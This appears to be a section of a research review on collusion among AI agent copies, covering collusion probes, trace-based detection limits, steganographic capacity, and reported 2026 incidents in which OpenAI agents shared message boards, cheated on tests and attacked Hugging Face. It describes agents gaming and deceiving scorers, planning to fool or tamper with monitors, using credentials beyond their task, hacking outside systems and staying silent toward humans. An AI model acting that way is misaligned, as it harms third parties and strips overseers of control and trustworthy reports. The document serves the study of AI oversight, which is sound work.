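In the benchmark's instructed scenarios, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent meant to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all run by the open model Qwen3-14B.

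The published type of probe did about as well as guessing at telling colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra note saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so most of what the probe had picked up was in the prompt. In a code-review task, the AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.75, so some of the signal there came from elsewhere.

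Detection results also depend on whether a detector scores a run before or after the vote. In the core scenarios, a run counts as successful collusion if the colluders vote for their chosen option, so a detector that scores it after the vote can succeed by looking at the votes. A rule that used only the votes had an AUROC of 0.99. The table shows how detectors performed when they scored runs before the vote, with thresholds that flagged 1% of honest groups.

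| Detector | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B reading the discussion | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 24B reading the discussion | 25% | 0.67 |
| Published type of probe | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 0.91 |

The top row reports one of the few direct tests of whether a model can detect collusion among copies of itself. Qwen3-14B did better than chance but missed nine attempts in ten. Its AUROC was no lower than that of the larger Mistral model from another company, so there is no sign that it was more lenient towards its copies, although it caught fewer attempts than Mistral at the strict threshold. Both monitors' AUROC rose to 0.97 after the vote, when the result revealed the collusion but the committee had already made its decision.

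The scores were low partly because the text often contained little to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's chosen option before the vote. These attempts mostly failed, so missing them did less harm than the figure suggests. Mohsin and Rahman also built a reader that was given the option each agent had publicly supported in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. The Mistral monitor caught 25%, so 5% cannot be the upper limit for monitors that read text, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as one. The discussions must contain clues other than the agents' stated positions, such as tone or the way an argument develops.

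To detect the decision to collude itself, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but said that complying was optional. All agents received the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused could not rely on the prompt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios and 0.73 when the instruction was removed from the context, so the activations seem to carry some information about the choice. Adding more examples did not improve the probe, which still missed more than half of the attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

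They also trained a collusive goal into the weights of some agents and removed it from every prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. This promising result comes from the case closest to two copies that share a hidden aim. However, the old threshold no longer worked. It flagged every group with the trained goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training and 28% of those with no extra training. The probe may also have responded to some other trace that the colluders' replies left in the weights.

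Methods that compare agents within a group need at least one honest agent in the group. If the actor and the monitor are copies with the same hidden aim, neither stands out from the other. The developer then has to compare them with other models, after establishing that those models are honest.

It is still unclear how well these findings apply to spontaneous collusion. On a set of released episodes in which agents colluded openly without instructions, the probe trained with refusers did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on the words in the conversation had an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents said what they were doing.

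### Detection from traces alone

Companies whose agents meet in a shared marketplace cannot inspect one another's activations or prompts. They see only traces, meaning the messages the agents send, the tools they use and when they act. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) describes a detector for this situation. So far, the paper offers a design and a theoretical argument but no measured results, and the figures in its tables are placeholders that show what results might look like.

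The detector looks for statistical links between what agents say and the outcomes across many runs. If a supplier's remarks predict which of its competitors will win the next auction, the remarks may contain an agreement. The detector then shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the links weaken, as they should if particular agents are working together. It combines these results with measures of unusual wording, timing and tool use into one score, and sets the threshold using runs known to be free of collusion. Ghanem plans to test it against colluders that keep changing their code in response to the detector.

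Such links can also arise without collusion. An honest supplier that complains about rising costs may well lose the next auction, so its remarks would also predict the outcome. The threshold accounts for this only if the innocent runs contain the same patterns.

Ghanem's theoretical argument applies to traces the same limit that Pinsker's inequality sets for hidden messages in Cachin's theory. If the relative entropy is ε, then:

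share caught ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε/2)

With ε = 0.005, √(ε/2) is 0.05, so a detector that flags 1% of innocent traces can catch at most 6% of collusive ones. If the overseer sees only a quarter of the messages, ε falls to about a quarter of its value and the limit drops to about 3.5%. Keeping records raises the limit, because ε adds up over independent messages.

Sending more information usually makes ε larger, so colluders that exchange a lot are easier to catch. Ghanem expects to find a rate of communication below which detection is hopeless in practice. He also expects access to tools to make detection harder, because it gives agents more places to hide information. The paper does not yet have the measurements needed to estimate that rate for current models. In its examples, colluders would need only one to three bits per round, enough to name the agent that should win.

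The same limit applies to a monitor that reviews patches. A developer would learn little from a single approval, because one description and one verdict make a very short trace. A record of several thousand reviews could show whether verdicts depend on features of the description unrelated to the code. Such a dependence would be suspicious even if nobody could decode the message, though it could also reflect a bias toward familiar wording rather than collusion.

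### How well models hide messages

In all the experiments with hidden messages, the models had some help. Denamganaï supplied the code and scripted the messages. The blackjack players in NARCBench invented new signals for each game, but they could first discuss them in a private channel. This shows that current open models can, at least some of the time, agree on a simple signal and use it in ordinary conversation, though not what they could do without talking beforehand. It also shows that strong monitors may not notice the signals.

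Rose and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a coding environment and shared resources for coordination enabled language models to implement secure steganography. In 2025 work by Mathew and colleagues, badly designed training rewards led models to develop simple forms of hidden communication without being instructed to. Denamganaï reports that in the same work, models trained to withstand rewording of their messages could still convey a single bit more than 90% of the time.

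Without help of this kind, current models seem to have limited ability to hide messages, so Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden messages in most of their tests of the steganographic gap. Rewording the text limits this ability further. Denamganaï cites a 2023 study in which rewording left the researchers' own coding schemes with a capacity of about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is roughly 170 words, about the length of a detailed description of a patch, and 3 bits are enough to pick one of eight alternatives.

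That is far too little to pass on a plan, but more than the one bit a monitor needs to tell a real backdoor from a planted one. So modest abilities could already matter if two copies could agree on what the bit means. Starting the monitor from a blank conversation removes the private discussion that the blackjack players depended on. The copies would then have to rely on whatever their weights lead them both to expect. The closest measurement of that is still the finding that models from the same family match more often in word games.

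## What instances of one model did together outside collusion experiments

In two incidents in 2026, many agents, all apparently from OpenAI, cooperated without being asked to or given a code. They found places to leave messages for one another and used the messages to cheat on tests. None of the agents had been assigned to judge another's work, so the incidents are better evidence about whether copies cooperate than about whether one copy would report another. Investigators later used an OpenAI model to read what the agents had done, which was the closest thing to monitoring in either incident.

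### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that one agent had set up on a shared internal service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

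About 95% of the attackers were instances of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two were probably roughly similar in ability.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across traces of other agents doing the same. Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

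Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a model would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent days on plans to get past the monitor they imagined. In METR's account, they wanted to fool it or tamper with it, and there is no sign that they expected it to cover for them. These plans led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scoring.

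The 700 attackers were a little under 60% of the agents on the board, but many of the others may have had no chance to join because runs started and ended at different times. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board was about ways to deceive the scorer. A small share of agents kept to their own tasks.

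### How the agents divided the work

One agent became the main organiser. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it notes and let it take over. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that could be traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. When one agent fell silent while it was responsible for a shared file, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other. But the rules sometimes achieved little. For example, one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when none came.

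Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. Organisers looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressured them to volunteer. They also persuaded one agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run so that the others could learn from it. It reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", because it believed the scorer would disqualify it for having seen the answer too early. Other volunteers were in the same position, so they probably gave up less than it appears. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment called off its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

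Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. METR found few explicit trades and did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. A copy that wanted only its own reward would have had less reason to act this way, so the behavior fits better with agents that value one another's success. It also fits with agents that follow requests out of habit. METR notes that the agents may have taken assignments on the board as instructions, and a model trained to do what users ask may not distinguish sharply between a user and another agent that sounds confident.

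### Readable messages that people overlooked

The agents wrote to one another in terse but readable English, mostly in capital letters with underscores between words. OpenAI, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), quotes a note that an agent left during an earlier training run: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents also encoded files, apparently to send them in small pieces rather than to hide them. METR's list of file types includes 28 files in a format that OpenSSL uses for encrypted data, but METR does not discuss their contents.

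Similar weights may still have helped the agents understand one another. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests this was possible because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This would be a natural example of copies relying on common expectations, but METR did not test whether a model from another developer would have understood less.

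Although the messages were readable, OpenAI was slow to act on them. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and wiped the board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had new boards running the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents had not recognised how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

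Anyone on the board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted keys for this purpose and sent 429 signed messages. Schroeder de Witt expects authentication to defeat overseers who pose as partners, and these agents had taken a small step towards it without help. A signature proved that two messages came from the same author, but not that the author was another agent. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

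### Stated reasons for joining

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons for joining the attack in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
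| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, the agents joined mainly because they shared a problem, and loyalty to other agents was a fairly minor reason. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

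It is hard to know how much the agents' behavior depended on their being copies, because nobody gave the same impossible tasks and message board to agents from several developers. The two OpenAI models can be roughly compared. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts in METR's largest set (122 of 1,196) but only about 5% of the attackers, so its agents on the board were perhaps half as likely to join the attack as the research model's.

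OpenAI calls the research model highly persistent, which would explain this difference as well as loyalty among its copies would. Differences in when the agents started or how long they could run might explain it equally well. The instances of GPT-5.6 Sol that did join were cooperating mostly with a different model, so cooperation evidently didn't require identical weights.

### Objections and silence

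Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use credentials it should not have had. At least once, one agent also restrained another. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had earlier found working Hugging Face credentials.

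No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

This silence is weaker evidence about monitors than it may seem. An agent during a test has its own work to do, no instruction to report others and no obvious person to tell, while a monitor only has to answer a direct question. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments answered such a question falsely, but the agents in July were never asked one. Reporting would also have exposed the agent's own cheating and might have ended the help it was getting, and a monitor that had done nothing wrong would have neither of these reasons to keep quiet.

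### Whether training had encouraged cooperation

The July attack is evidence that large-scale cooperation between copies can arise without anyone intending it, but not that copies cooperate without any training to do so. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and METR did not investigate how far this explained their behaviour. OpenAI also reports that the research model had gone through training while agents had access to an earlier, unintended message board. If the board helped agents complete their tasks, training would have rewarded them for using it.

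The origin of that earlier board is better evidence. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the board was then too new for training to have rewarded its use, though deliberate training in collaboration may have prepared the agents for it.

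OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. METR also mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026 by researchers from the Nightingale collective, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki. DseWiki is a German programming site that anyone can edit, and it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

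The posts appeared under 3,700 names that the agents had chosen for themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents shared test answers, discussed ways around the restrictions on them, and considered impersonating the site's moderators. If each name belonged to a different agent, each agent averaged about five posts, compared with about 53 messages per agent on the July board, not counting files. But an agent can use several names or share one with other agents, so the number of agents is uncertain. We also cannot tell from the names whether the agents were copies of a single model.

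The posts were attributed to OpenAI partly because the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. As further evidence, ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Neither fact is strong evidence by itself, since anyone can claim to be an OpenAI agent and Azure has many other customers.

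Seetharaman and Satter provided better support in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report that also relied on two people familiar with the matter. Those two people said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on the German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

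Willison describes the agents' task in this episode as web research, while Ars Technica thought the test probably measured hacking ability. Ars Technica gives the duration as six weeks and Fortune (2026) as roughly two months. The posts are a less complete record than METR had for July, because they show what the agents told one another but not their private reasoning. An agent that recognised the cheating and decided to say nothing would look the same in the posts as one that never considered the question.

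Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that, within days, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had posted messages or taken other unauthorised actions. Most of the later finds were small, and OpenAI had not confirmed them when Axios wrote about the search.

Researchers could find these cases because the agents had written on public pages. Agents that came across such a page and ignored it left no trace, so the known cases show that this kind of cooperation happens but not how often. METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, and The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically. To estimate how often copies cooperate, companies would also have to log runs in which agents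 could have cooperated in the same way but didn't.

### A model that read its copies' transcripts

The transcripts from July were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About a tenth of the transcripts came from other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from the research model of comparable scale. This put GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly the position of a monitor reviewing its equals, though METR did not design it as a test of monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol could also see the agents' chains of thought, which many monitors cannot.

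METR found that the reader often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with the description "isolated diagnostics". The reader's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. METR then gave the case to a second AI reviewer, which suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

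The reader also missed some deception. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had faked in small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. An early search for deception missed these. A later search for tampering found the 96 but missed several others, including one by the agent that founded the board. METR thinks the reader missed such entries mostly because the faking was complicated and hard to follow. Nobody knows how many transcripts contained faked entries, so the share the reader caught is also unknown. The reader also flagged ten cases in which an agent supposedly considered alerting a human, but between four and seven of these were false alarms.

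Cooney and colleagues' judge appeared to do better, detecting most lies when it could read the actor's reasoning, but it assessed answers to single questions. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the reader had to work out which parts mattered. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the reader's errors, though the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the reader.

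METR could not rule out that the reader was covering for the agents. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR suggests that reading about so much cooperation might have made collusion more salient to the reader. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

A simpler explanation for the charitable summaries is that a model may take on the viewpoint of whatever it reads, whoever wrote it. The prompts may also have contributed, since METR got somewhat better results by changing them. METR did not compare how the reader treated transcripts from its own copies and from the research model, or give the same material to another company's model. Either comparison would help to separate leniency towards copies from general credulity.

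OpenAI claims that its production guardrails, which were not active in these tests, would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible for an attack that hundreds of agents discussed in readable English, but it is little evidence of whether the guardrails would catch a single bad patch with an innocent description. OpenAI also plans to monitor chains of thought more widely.
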